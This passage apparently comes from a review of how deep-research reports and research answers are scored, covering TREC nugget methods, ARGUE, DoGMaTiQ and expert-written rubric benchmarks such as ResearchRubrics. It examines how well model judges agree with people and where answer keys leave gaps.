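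Models were poor at reproducing individual relevance grades. Of the 36 runs that tried, the best matched the assessor's grade 34% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21. AutoNuggetizer accepts any passage graded 1 or higher as a source of nuggets, so a grading error affects nugget scoring only when it confuses a 0 with a higher grade. Confusing a 2 with a 3, for example, has no effect.

### What changed in 2026

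Zendel and colleagues, who entered seven runs from RMIT, describe the 2026 track. It had 119 narratives and a new collection, ClimbMix, of about 563 million documents. The length limit rose from 400 to 1,024 words, which brings the task closer to the reports that deep-research agents write. The RMIT systems were also agents, and most of them planned, searched repeatedly, kept a store of evidence and revised their drafts.

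The organisers also tried three kinds of answer key. For a first batch of 17 narratives, people wrote rubrics based on what they thought a good answer needed. For a second batch of 25, people wrote nuggets by hand and AutoNuggetizer produced a separate set. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the answers against all three kinds of key.

| Key | Narratives | Track median, vital-strict | Track maximum, vital-strict |
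|---|---|---|---|
| Human rubrics | 17 | 0.716 | 0.892 |
| Handwritten nuggets | 25 | 0.488 | 0.729 |
| Automatic nuggets | 25 | 0.155 | 0.666 |

The last two rows use the same narratives and the same judge, so the keys must account for the difference. The median with handwritten nuggets is three times the median with automatic ones, even though two narratives had no vital nuggets in the handwritten key and counted as zero for every run. In 2025, model-written keys had instead given somewhat higher scores than edited ones. So no fixed correction can convert a score on one kind of key into a score on the other.

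The scores still didn't reliably distinguish the best systems. RMIT's four leading runs scored between 0.790 and 0.892 on the vital points in the human rubrics, but Zendel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among them on this or any other official coverage score. With 17 or 25 narratives, a gap of 0.1 between two good runs may be due to chance.

The track also asked people to choose the better of two answers. In the first batch, assessors judged the answers as a whole. They preferred RMIT's run based on the open-weight model GLM-5 to one based on the proprietary GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 of 17 narratives, although the GLM-5 run covered fewer vital points (0.853 against 0.892). On a narrative about school safety, the GLM-5 answer scored 0.250 on the vital points and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the GPT-5.6 Sol answer scored 0.750 and won six of 14.

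In the second batch, assessors wrote nuggets from the documents before they compared answers, and this time the GPT-5.6 Sol run came out ahead. That might mean writing nuggets makes people value coverage more, but the two batches used different narratives and the result wasn't statistically significant.

Coverage scores and preference comparisons were, however, consistent for one obvious failure. The GLM-5 system was asked to add a citation to the first sentence of a 922-word draft but returned only that 21-word sentence, which its software accepted as the finished report. The answer scored zero for coverage and lost all eight of its preference comparisons.

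### Nuggets as questions with answers

In a parallel line of work at TREC, each nugget is a question with one or more acceptable answers. Mayfield et al. proposed this design, named ARGUE, in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024). AutoNuggetizer looks for nuggets in the answer as a whole and ignores its citations, whereas ARGUE evaluates a report sentence by sentence. A judge decides whether each sentence's citations support it and whether the sentence answers any of the nugget questions (Dietz et al., *Insider Knowledge*, 2026).

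The verdicts produce two scores. Nugget recall is the share of questions that the report answers correctly, and sentence precision measures how well the citations support the report's sentences. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) also sets out rules for some special cases. A sentence that repeats an earlier statement doesn't need another citation. A report can earn credit for correctly stating that the collection doesn't answer a question. Ordinary nuggets have no equivalent of this credit because they are facts that someone has already found.

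Separating the question from its answers avoids some of the repetition in lists of statements. AutoNuggetizer's key for the slave trade has one vital nugget for firearms and another for textiles and ironware. With ARGUE, a single question could ask what the rulers received for captives and accept all of these as answers. The key's writer then decides whether a report must give every answer or just one, so a report that mentions only firearms gets either no credit or full credit. AutoNuggetizer makes this decision implicitly when it splits facts into nuggets, while ARGUE requires the writer to make it explicitly.

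Checking one sentence at a time could also miss an answer that a report spreads over two sentences. This risk is probably greatest for explanations and comparisons.

Assessors used ARGUE by hand in 2024 for a pilot at NeuCLIR, a TREC track in which systems write English reports from news articles in other languages. Auto-ARGUE is an open-source program that uses a language model to make the same judgements. Its developers, Walden and colleagues, compared it with the assessors on the NeuCLIR runs, using human-written nuggets, and reported a tau of 0.73. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *DoGMaTiQ* and got 0.63. After consulting the developers, they attributed the drop to random variation in the language model's output and to later versions of the program, which judge more strictly. Anyone comparing Auto-ARGUE scores from different papers therefore needs to know which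 version produced them.

RAGTIME, the successor to NeuCLIR, gave systems news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports 61 runs, 47 of them multilingual, and compares Auto-ARGUE with the assessors on some of the topics. Li and colleagues cite the tau from that comparison as 0.549, and got 0.578 in their own test. Both figures are well below those for AutoNuggetizer, although the tracks differ in languages, topics and judges as well as scoring methods.

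### Writing the questions automatically

Auto-ARGUE checks reports, but people still have to write the nuggets. Li and colleagues built DoGMaTiQ to generate them. For each relevant document, a language model first writes a summary in the document's own language, because questions written directly from a full article tend to focus on minor details. The model then uses the summary to write one to six questions with answers in English, writing each answer before its question to discourage fabrication.

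Many of these questions ask for the same thing in different words. A small model picks out pairs that look alike, and a larger one confirms which are paraphrases. DoGMaTiQ merges each group into one question and keeps all the answers, so "305 feet" and "93 meters" both count for the height of the Statue of Liberty. A language model removes implausible answers and decides whether a report must give one answer or all of them.

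The last stage chooses 20 questions. Language models rate each question on most of the 19 criteria, such as clarity, relevance and fit with what the requester wants to know. A statistical classifier, trained with human-written nuggets as good examples, combines the ratings into a ranking.

Li and colleagues tested the resulting keys on RAGTIME and NeuCLIR. Every row of the table below uses Auto-ARGUE for the checking, but the columns use different human benchmarks.

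| Source of the nuggets | RAGTIME: human nuggets, checked by Auto-ARGUE | RAGTIME: human nuggets, checked by people | NeuCLIR: human nuggets, checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoGMaTiQ | 0.734 | 0.505 | 0.586 |
| 20 random questions from DoGMaTiQ's candidates | 0.591 | 0.372 | 0.552 |
| GINGER, an earlier generator | 0.640 | 0.421 | – |
| People | – | 0.578 | 0.630 |

The 0.734 compares two keys with Auto-ARGUE as the judge for both, so mistakes that Auto-ARGUE makes with both keys don't affect it. Against scoring done entirely by people, the figure falls to 0.505. Human-written nuggets with Auto-ARGUE reach only 0.578, so automating the key as well lowers the figure by just another 0.07. On RAGTIME, most of the disagreement about how to rank runs therefore appears once a program does the checking, and better automatic nuggets could remove only a small part of it.

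DoGMaTiQ's selection of questions helped much more on RAGTIME than on NeuCLIR, where 20 random questions did almost as well. Li and colleagues also tried choosing the questions that came up in the most documents. On RAGTIME this did worse than picking at random, with a tau of 0.541 against 0.591 in one comparison, so how often sources repeat a fact was evidently a poor guide to whether an assessor would want it in the report.

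The choice of model mattered even more. When Llama wrote the questions instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tau in the same comparison fell from 0.734 to 0.319. Li and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to ten runs that had used Llama to generate nuggets while writing their reports, and so scored unusually well on questions from the same model.

Tau can also be high because many of the systems are weak and any method would rank them at the bottom. Li and colleagues cite a case in which rankings based on automatic and human relevance grades had a tau of 0.89 across 75 systems, but only 0.51 among the top 20. To test their own method, DoGMaTiQ, they used only the run that each RAGTIME team had marked as its highest priority, 12 in all. DoGMaTiQ's tau stayed about the same, at 0.748, while GINGER's fell from 0.640 to 0.545. This is encouraging, though 12 runs make only 66 pairs, and a team's first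 choice isn't always its best run.

Two sets of nuggets can rank systems similarly even when their questions differ. For a NeuCLIR topic on the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues matched each of the ten human-written nuggets to the closest one from DoGMaTiQ. Only two pairs were effectively the same question. The other eight covered many of the same matters, such as the meteorite's composition and age, but weren't equivalent, and in one pair the questions were entirely different. A report could answer one question in that pair and miss the other. Such differences may help explain why scores on single topics varied so widely even where the averages over all 16 RAGTIME topics ranked the runs similarly.

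## Expert-written rubrics in scholarly and deep-research benchmarks

A nugget is a fact, and the judge only has to check whether the answer contains it. Much of what people want from a research report is not a single fact. For example, someone choosing between two treatments wants a comparison, and someone reading a forecast wants to know how weak the evidence is. A rubric criterion can require either, because it describes what the answer should do without specifying which facts it must use.

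One prompt in the RESEARCHRUBRICS benchmark (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether social media has done society more good or more harm. An answer earns 5 points if it identifies at least five areas of society that social media affects, and 3 points if it discusses a law or regulation that responds to those effects. It loses 4 points if it makes blanket claims without citations, particularly about mental health.

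A list of nuggets for this prompt would have to name the areas, and an answer would get no credit for an important one that the list's writer had overlooked. The criterion accepts any five, but an answer that covers twelve earns no more than one that covers five. The judge also has more to decide, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a blanket claim, whereas it is fairly easy to tell whether an answer mentions firearms.

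### How a weighted rubric becomes a score

Rubrics that subtract points need a small change to the weighted average. Sharma and colleagues use this formula:

score = Σ(weight × credit) over all criteria / Σ(weight) over the criteria with positive weights

Credit is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator leaves out negative weights so that an answer that earns every positive point and makes none of the listed errors scores 1.

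Four criteria for the town council's question about lead pipes show how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the digging can raise lead levels for a time | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Compares replacing the whole pipe with replacing only the town's part | +3 | Partly met | 1.5 |
| Bases its cost estimate on figures from a town that has finished the work | +2 | Not met | 0 |
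| Tells residents that their water is safe as soon as the new pipe is in | −4 | Met | −4 |

The points add up to 2.5 and the positive weights to 10, so the score is 0.25. For the last criterion, "met" means the answer contains the error. Without that error, the answer would have scored 0.65.

An answer that avoids the error but gives only half of the warning and nothing else earns 2.5 points and also scores 0.25, although it contains far less of what the council needs to know. The council can't tell from the total alone whether an answer left things out or got something wrong. An answer that contained only the false reassurance would have a negative score, −0.40.

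Some rubrics handle errors without negative weights. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, turn each prohibition into an ordinary requirement, for example that the answer should not make a certain false claim about an algorithm's speed. The score is the share of requirements the answer meets, all weighted equally. An answer can therefore earn credit by omitting a topic altogether. If the four lead-pipe criteria took this form, a blank page would score 1/4 because it does not include the claim that the water is safe, whereas it scores zero when that claim has a negative weight.

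### Lists of ingredients for scientific questions

Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench to test OpenScholar, a system that searches scientific papers and writes answers with citations. Experts list the ingredients of a good answer and mark each as required or optional, much as TREC's assessors marked nuggets as vital or okay. The score combines these ingredients with general criteria, such as length, that apply to every question.

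Only the ingredients part of the score measures completeness, so high marks on the general criteria can hide a large omission. If the general criteria make up 40% of the score and the ingredients 60%, an answer that satisfies all the general criteria but contains only half of the ingredients scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70.

ScholarQA-CS2, a later benchmark for computer science questions, still uses ingredients, but a program writes the list. It belongs to AstaBench, a set of tests that the US research institute Ai2 made for scientific agents. The program takes candidate ingredients from the answers of the systems under test and labels each one "answer critical" or "valuable". According to *AstaBench* (2025), the coverage score is a weighted average in which a critical ingredient counts twice as much as a valuable one. If a question has four critical and three valuable ingredients, an answer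 with three critical ones and one valuable one scores (3 × 2 + 1) / (4 × 2 + 3) = 0.64.

Unlike the TREC assessors' nuggets, this list comes only from systems' answers, so it might favour the systems that supplied it. The AstaBench developers tested for this by leaving a system out when they extracted the ingredients, then comparing that system's coverage score with its score when all ten systems were included.

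All the ingredients concern content. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examines how well the benchmark works, contrasts them with rubrics that also award points for structure, clarity and formatting. The benchmark's developers asked experts to compare the automatic lists with lists written by people and other lists written by models.

Coverage is only one of the four measures in ScholarQA-CS2. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses the benchmark's 100 test questions, lists the other three as answer precision, citation precision and citation recall. Answer precision falls when the judge flags paragraphs as irrelevant to the question. The two citation measures concern how well sources support the text. If all four measures count equally, a system that scores 0.60 on coverage and 0.95 on the other three would score 0.86 overall.

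Ai2 reported in its launch announcement, *AstaBench*, that Elicit, SciSpace Deep Review and its own Asta Scholar QA each scored about 85% or more on ScholarQA-CS2 in August 2025. These totals don't mean that the answers contained 85% of the important ingredients.

Ai2's *AstaBench update* (April 2026) adds newer general-purpose models. GPT-5.5 narrowly beat the best Claude run on literature understanding, the category that includes ScholarQA-CS2, but the top scores had risen only moderately since August 2025. The category also tests whether agents can find papers, so its scores are an even weaker measure of completeness than the ScholarQA-CS2 total.

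For the update, Ai2 also had to replace its judge model, which had been retired. It switched to a newer model from the same family and rescored the earlier answers. The ScholarQA-CS2 scores stayed close to the originals, whereas a similar switch on another AstaBench test produced a noticeably stricter judge. In an earlier check, the developers had compared two Gemini models as judges for ScholarQA-CS2 and found a correlation of 0.995 between the scores they gave to systems. This suggests that the choice between those two models has little effect on how systems compare. But the models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, and a correlation between average scores can hide disagreements about individual ingredients.

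### Criteria mined from survey articles

Writing a rubric by hand is slow, but survey articles already contain much of what one needs because they review the research on a subject and explain what matters in it. *ResearchQA* (2025) derives about 21,400 questions across 75 fields, along with their criteria, from these articles. The criteria still draw on experts' published work, but no expert has to write a new rubric for each question.

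The systems must answer in 250 words, with citations. The developers set this limit because judges can favour longer answers. The limit also makes the task quite different from writing a deep-research report, since an answer of perhaps ten sentences must leave out a good deal.

The judge rates how well the answer covers each criterion on a five-point scale, and the coverage score is the average rating as a percentage of the maximum. *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives the five levels as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Four criteria rated 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 produce a coverage score of 56%, whereas strict scoring would give 25% because the answer fully covers only one of them. This coverage score combines how many points an answer includes with how thoroughly it treats them, so it isn't comparable with nugget recall. General criteria for style and formatting could inflate scores on ScholarQABench, but they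 don't inflate this one because it consists entirely of coverage.

In June 2026, Mei and colleagues reported 73.7% coverage for an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained with rubrics. The best of the other small models they tested reached 69.9%. Comparing such figures across papers is risky because researchers run the benchmark differently. *DEEPRUBRIC*, also from June 2026, uses 200 of the questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. *Dr.Credit*, from September, uses 776 questions, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge.

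### Weighted criteria from AI researchers

ResearcherBench has 65 questions on 34 subjects in AI research. Experienced AI researchers wrote its 931 criteria, an average of 14.3 per question. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

The coverage score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. It has no penalties or partial credit. If a question has five criteria with weights of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, an answer that misses one core finding (weight 3) and meets everything else scores 7/10 = 0.70. The weight labels suggest that the criteria are almost entirely about content, so the score is closer to a pure measure of completeness than most rubric totals. It still depends on what the researchers chose to include, and they all work in one discipline.

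*Autorubric* (2026), which describes a general program for grading with rubrics, tested how much the results depend on the judge. In March 2026, its developers published scores for research agents from Google (Gemini), OpenAI and xAI (Grok 3), each graded by two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges ranked Google's agent first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, though the gap between the first two was within the margin of error. As in the TREC tracks, the judges agreed on the ranking but only moderately on individual criteria.

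### How people wrote ResearchRubrics

ResearchRubrics covers a wider range of questions than the scientific benchmarks. Its 101 prompts include requests for business plans, historical analysis, technical documentation, consumer advice and fiction that needs research. The writers adapted ideas from forums and question-and-answer sites. Each prompt has 20 to 43 criteria, with an average of about 26 and a total of 2,593. One verdict therefore moves an answer's score by about 4 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 7 in ResearcherBench.

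Three people worked on each prompt. One drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them and sent them back until both people were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The example about social media began as a casual question with vague criteria such as "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?". The final version of that criterion required at least five areas and listed examples. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or nearly 28 hours per prompt.

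Sharma and colleagues kept language models out of rubric writing because they worried about anchoring, which Pradeep and colleagues had suspected among TREC's assessors. Each rubric took about ten times as long to write as a key that TREC's assessors wrote by hand, though TREC's questions were much simpler.

Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing and evaluating tasks. Rubric writers chose areas they were familiar with, but they didn't have to be specialists in the subject of each prompt, so an engineer with an interest in history could have written the rubric for a historical question. Such a person can check that an answer does what the prompt asks, but may not know which unrequested facts a historian would consider essential.

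### Weights and types of criteria

Each criterion in ResearchRubrics has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 are for requirements without which the answer would be fundamentally flawed, and −4 and −5 are for errors that make it harmful or destroy its reasoning. Sharma and colleagues call these criteria mandatory. The rest are optional. Important features have a weight of 2 or 3, minor ones have a weight of 1, and less serious faults have the matching negative weights.

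"Mandatory" describes a criterion's importance but has no special effect on the score. An answer that misses a mandatory criterion worth 5 points can make up those points by meeting two optional ones worth 3 and 2. The TREC formula was much harsher, since an answer without any vital nuggets scored zero. Checking whether an answer meets the minimum requirements means looking at the mandatory criteria separately.

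The criteria also fall into six types:

| Type | What the judge checks | Share of all criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | Points that an informed reader would expect, though the prompt doesn't ask for them | 39.4% |
| Explicit requirements | Points that the prompt asks for | 27.7% |
| Synthesis | Connections and conclusions drawn from several sources or parts of the question | 15.8% |
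| Communication | Clarity, organisation and tone | 7.8% |
| Instruction following | Constraints such as a required format or a topic to avoid | 5.8% |
| References | Suitable citations that support the claims | 3.5% |

The explicit and implicit requirements come closest to measuring completeness, and together they make up 67% of the criteria. This figure is approximate because it ignores the criteria's weights and because some explicit requirements also concern correctness. Synthesis criteria can overlap with completeness too, since an answer that never draws the obvious conclusion from its evidence has left something out. Including all of them would raise the share to 83%.

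Implicit requirements deserve the most attention because they cover the omissions readers are least likely to notice. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a prompt to explain a medical treatment, where a good answer would also mention side effects or costs. In the lead-pipe example, the warning about brass taps would be an implicit requirement, and it would appear in the rubric only if one of the three people working on it knew about the problem.

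### How far model judges agree with people

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model judge receives the whole report and one criterion at a time. Under the instructions, which the first version of the paper includes in full, the judge must choose "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", explain its verdict, quote evidence from the report and list anything missing. AutoNuggetizer, by contrast, does not allow explanations. The ResearchRubrics judge also sees the criterion's weight, which might make it more reluctant to reject an answer on a point worth 5 than on a point worth 1.

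Nine people graded 303 reports, one from each of three deep-research agents for every prompt. To test GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, Sharma and colleagues then compared the models' grades with the human grades.

They measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each verdict, F1 combines how often people agreed when the model gave that verdict with how often the model agreed when people gave it. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

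Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest agreement, 0.76. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart.

The higher scores under two-way grading don't prove that it makes the judge any better at reading a report. The two-way verdicts come from relabelling every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes any disagreement where a person chose one of these labels and the model chose the other. Guessing is also easier with fewer options. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge that chose at random would have a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. That difference of 0.17 falls within the range of the observed gaps between two-way and three-way grading, which run from 0.16 to 0.22.

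Relabelling also removes the penalty when an answer partly meets a criterion with a negative weight. In the social media example, the judge finds that the answer covers five areas, says nothing about regulation and partly meets the negative criterion for blanket claims. Three-way grading gives it 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points out of 8, or 0.38. Two-way grading drops the two-point penalty and gives it 5/8 = 0.63. Sharma and colleagues describe two-way grading as measuring strict compliance, but it is strict only about what the answer should contain and is lenient about errors.

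After adjusting for the number of criteria of each type, Sharma and colleagues found that people and models disagreed most about references and relatively little about explicit and implicit requirements. This is encouraging for measuring completeness, because judging whether a report contains something seems to be easier than judging whether its citations are adequate.

### The effect of examples and longer wording

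Many of the criteria include short lists of examples, such as the names of laws that would count as government responses to social media. To test whether these help, Sharma and colleagues removed them and had the model grade the reports again. The model's agreement with human graders was higher with the examples, by 1 to 3 points out of 100 for two-way grading and 3 to 4 for three-way grading. These figures come from the paper's table of results; its text gives somewhat larger gains for two-way grading.

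A judge may treat the examples as a complete list and reject a good answer that isn't on it, which would undo the advantage of an open criterion. The instructions therefore state that the examples are correct but not exhaustive.

The other experiment had a language model expand each criterion. The results were much worse than with the original wording:

| Agent that wrote the reports | Original, two-way | Expanded, two-way | Original, three-way | Expanded, three-way |
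|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.724 | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Gemini | 0.760 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| OpenAI | 0.721 | 0.528 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

With binary grading, agreement on the expanded criteria was not far above chance. Sharma and colleagues think the longer versions shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis, and conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert work.

The instructions for the expansion suggest a more specific explanation. The model had to keep everything in the original, add definitions, examples and "any information that may be missing", and fit it all into one sentence of about 100 words. A criterion that had required one thing could easily end up requiring several. If the human grades were based on the original wording, people and models were then grading against different requirements. The experiment is good evidence against padding criteria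 in this way, but a model might still improve a criterion with a more careful edit or write a useful one from scratch.

### What the agents failed in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial agents in 2025. None of them reached 68%:

| Agent | Three-way grading | Two-way grading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

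The two kinds of grading rank the agents in the same order. Gemini's lead over OpenAI is small enough that a different set of 101 prompts might have reversed it, but both are well ahead of Perplexity.

Implicit requirements accounted for between 45% and 49% of the failed criteria in an average task, depending on the agent and the kind of grading. Explicit requirements accounted for 24% to 29%, and synthesis for 25% to 29%. These are shares of all failures, so they don't mean that the agents failed nearly half of the implicit requirements, although the paper sometimes discusses them as failure rates.

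A type with many criteria will usually produce many failures. Implicit requirements make up 39% of the rubric's criteria and 45% to 49% of the failures, so they failed somewhat more often than their number alone would predict. The averaging also leaves out tasks that have no criteria of a given type, which exaggerates the figures for less common types and allows the shares to add up to more than 100%. The evidence supports the claim that agents often missed requirements the prompt didn't state, but it gives only a rough idea of how much harder these were to meet than the stated ones.

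Sharma and colleagues also compared mandatory and optional criteria. Failures on explicit requirements tended to involve mandatory criteria, while failures on implicit requirements more often involved optional ones. They infer that the agents generally provided the basic context a reader would expect but missed the details that distinguish professional work. This inference may be right, but it depends on the rubric writers correctly judging which unrequested points were essential. If a writer without specialist knowledge had treated the warning about brass taps as a minor extra worth 1 point, missing it would have seemed like a lack of polish rather than a serious omission.

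The agents scored slightly lower on prompts that needed more steps of reasoning. Between prompts that needed one step and those that needed four or more dependent steps, Gemini's score fell from 71.9% to 66.1%, OpenAI's from 69.1% to 64.9% and Perplexity's from 59.3% to 55.9%. Sharma and colleagues call these drops sharp, though they are all under 6 points. Scores did not vary consistently with the range of subjects a prompt drew on. Gemini and OpenAI scored lowest on the broadest prompts, of which there were only 13, but Perplexity did about as well on those as on the narrowest.

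### Scores in September 2026

More recent agents have passed the 68% mark. The Chinese company Meituan published the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) in September. It compares Meituan's own agent with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using two-way grading with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. It also applies the weighted formula to each type of criterion separately:

| | LongCat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
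|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 79.8 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Explicit requirements | 87.0 | 83.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Implicit requirements | 79.5 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 60.3 |
| Synthesis | 78.9 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| Instruction following | 66.3 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 62.4 |
| Communication | 60.0 | 64.2 | 53.3 | 59.6 |
| References | 65.0 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 32.7 |

Compared with the two-way scores from 2025, OpenAI's agent has risen from 59.7% to 74.2% and Google's from 61.5% to 64.9%. These gains are approximate because Meituan scored the two agents only on prompts for which both had a graded report. Meituan also ran the ChatGPT agent with GPT-5.6 Sol but the Gemini agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash, so Google's agent may not have been at its best.

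Meituan's lead warrants more caution because the company reported the result itself and had used some of the benchmark's prompts while developing the agent. Claude's overall score comes from an outside source that Meituan couldn't fully check. Meituan also acknowledges that the judge can give different verdicts on identical text and that the reported results don't establish statistical significance.

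The scores by type are still more informative than the totals. ChatGPT scores 1.3 points higher than Claude overall, mainly because of explicit requirements and communication. The two are nearly tied on implicit requirements, and Claude is slightly ahead on synthesis and references. On these figures, a reader who can write a detailed prompt might reasonably prefer ChatGPT, but one who worries mostly about what they forgot to ask has no reason to prefer either.

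In the 2025 results, communication accounted for a fairly small share of failures, and Sharma and colleagues listed it among the agents' strengths. In 2026, it is one of the lowest-scoring criterion types for all four agents except Gemini, whose references score far lower. The agents may have changed, but the 2025 share was probably small largely because there were few communication criteria.

All four agents still score 7 to 16 points lower on implicit requirements than on explicit ones. More than a third of the criteria are implicit, so this gap has a large effect on the total. The gap is smallest for LongCat, whose planning stage uses one model to check a draft plan for missing questions and cases before the research for each section begins.

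## What the answer key itself leaves out

As the lead-pipe example showed, an answer gets no credit for a point the key's writer overlooked, so it can leave out something important and still get a perfect score. The gaps in a key depend on its source, which is usually one expert, one reference report, one set of retrieved documents or one language model.

### Where single sources fall short

For *Thomson*, the person who wrote each query also researched it, then revised the query and its rubric together until the rubric described the best response. This spares agents from guessing at obscure requirements. But if the writer never came across a point, the rubric will omit it and the revised query is unlikely to hint at it. The rubrics had to be clear enough for another professional in the same field, with no experience of the query's niche, to score reports correctly. That person can apply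 the rubric but would struggle to notice what it lacks.

A second expert who only reviews a finished list of criteria may miss what it leaves out. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, instructed experts to write criteria covering every aspect of a perfect response. An independent expert then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the agreement rate was 93.9%. That is good evidence that the criteria belong in the key, but marking the listed criteria does not show whether others are missing.

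An experiment in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem. The researchers damaged copies of 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks in several ways, including deleting half the criteria. They then calculated the content validity ratio, a measure from educational testing. If n of a panel's N members call a criterion essential, its ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), so four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. Deleting criteria did not lower the average ratio much, because the remaining criteria were as essential as before. The obvious sign of damage was that the list was shorter than the original, but a real answer key has no complete original to compare it with.

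A key built from retrieved documents also depends on what the search finds. DoGMaTiQ, for example, takes its documents from an existing search program. Li and colleagues note that their later check on the answers can only remove material, and they think this matters little because so many candidates remain. That is reasonable for points that several documents mention, but if only one document contained a point and the search missed it, no later step can add it.

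Keys written by a model from the prompt alone have larger gaps. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares keys generated by five methods with human-written criteria for everyday prompts, such as coding and chat. The generated keys recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The missing human criteria are more worrying than the unmatched generated ones. The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh. Most of the human keys have four to six items, while three of the five methods produced 13 to 15 on average, so many generated criteria would go unmatched even if they were sensible.

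One prompt was a request for a program to convert database queries from one language to another in "all the cases". The human-written key required the answer to state that this was unrealistic and to list the cases it covered. The model-written key was based on a literal reading of the request and required particular programming tools. As a result, the judge accepted an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case and rejected one that acknowledged its limits.

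Generating more keys didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash chose the better of two answers about 57% of the time with up to 32 generated keys per prompt, compared with 85% with eight human criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026), whose test sets include ResearchRubrics, found that model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of human rubrics but not their fine detail. After seeing rubrics for similar questions, the models wrote rubrics closer to the human ones.

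These comparisons might understate the overlap, since two keys can describe the same qualities in different words. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tests this by changing the answers. In 82% to 87% of cases where a changed answer newly met a generated criterion, its score on the expert rubric did not improve. An agent could therefore work hard to satisfy a generated key without getting much closer to what the expert wanted.

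The same model may also write a noticeably different key the next time. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compares three keys generated independently for each coding task. The keys were similar in length and gave each category nearly the same weight. But the scores for a given piece of code had a standard deviation of 0.081 between keys, about four times the 0.020 between repeated judgments with one key. Judging an answer five times with one key therefore makes its score look more precise than it is.

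### How much one expert report covers

ResearchQA takes the criteria for each question from one survey article, and some other benchmarks use one expert report. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, measured how much that choice affects the answer key. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial reports that 64 institutions issued between January and September 2026 and sorted them into 99 research types, each covering one kind of analysis in one industry, such as the operations and value of oil and gas producers. The median type has 30 reports.

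A language model broke each report down into the questions it answered. A model then grouped equivalent questions within each type, and a second model checked the groups. Wang and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than three reports addressed, unless they judged a question to have distinct analytical value. This left 921 questions, which they divided into 8,160 yes-or-no checks.

One question about oil and gas producers is which verifiable capabilities give a firm an advantage over its peers, and whether the advantage can last. Fourteen of the 21 reports in the pool address it. A good answer has three parts: it names capabilities and gives figures for them, compares the firm with named peers, and explains what could preserve or erode the advantage. Each part's score is the share of its checks that pass, but an answer that uses an industry average in place of named peers gets zero for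 the second part. A report that passes every check on the first part, uses an industry average in the second and passes half the checks on the third scores (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.50. The key doesn't state what the advantage is, so the question can be used for any firm of this type.

For each type, Wang and colleagues turned the topic of one report into a request, and ten agents wrote answers. They scored the answers with the full key, then recalculated the scores from the same verdicts using only the questions that a particular report or group of reports had addressed.

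For the median report type, a single report covered 54% of the questions on average. The average ranged from 14% to 83% across types, partly because reports have different purposes. Reports on individual companies covered 73%, while retrospective reviews covered 33%. Length made less difference, since even the longest third of reports covered only 63%.

Coverage rose quickly when Wang and colleagues combined reports. The table shows means over types and random draws, so the figure for one report differs slightly from the median above. Tau measures how closely the ranking of the ten agents matches their ranking on the full key.

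| Reports behind the key | Questions covered | Tau | Tau with the same number of random questions | Draws with a different top agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0% |

Shortening the answer key changes the ranking of the agents somewhat, even when the remaining questions are picked at random. But a key made from one report changes the ranking more than a random key of the same length, so it also matters which questions the report covers.

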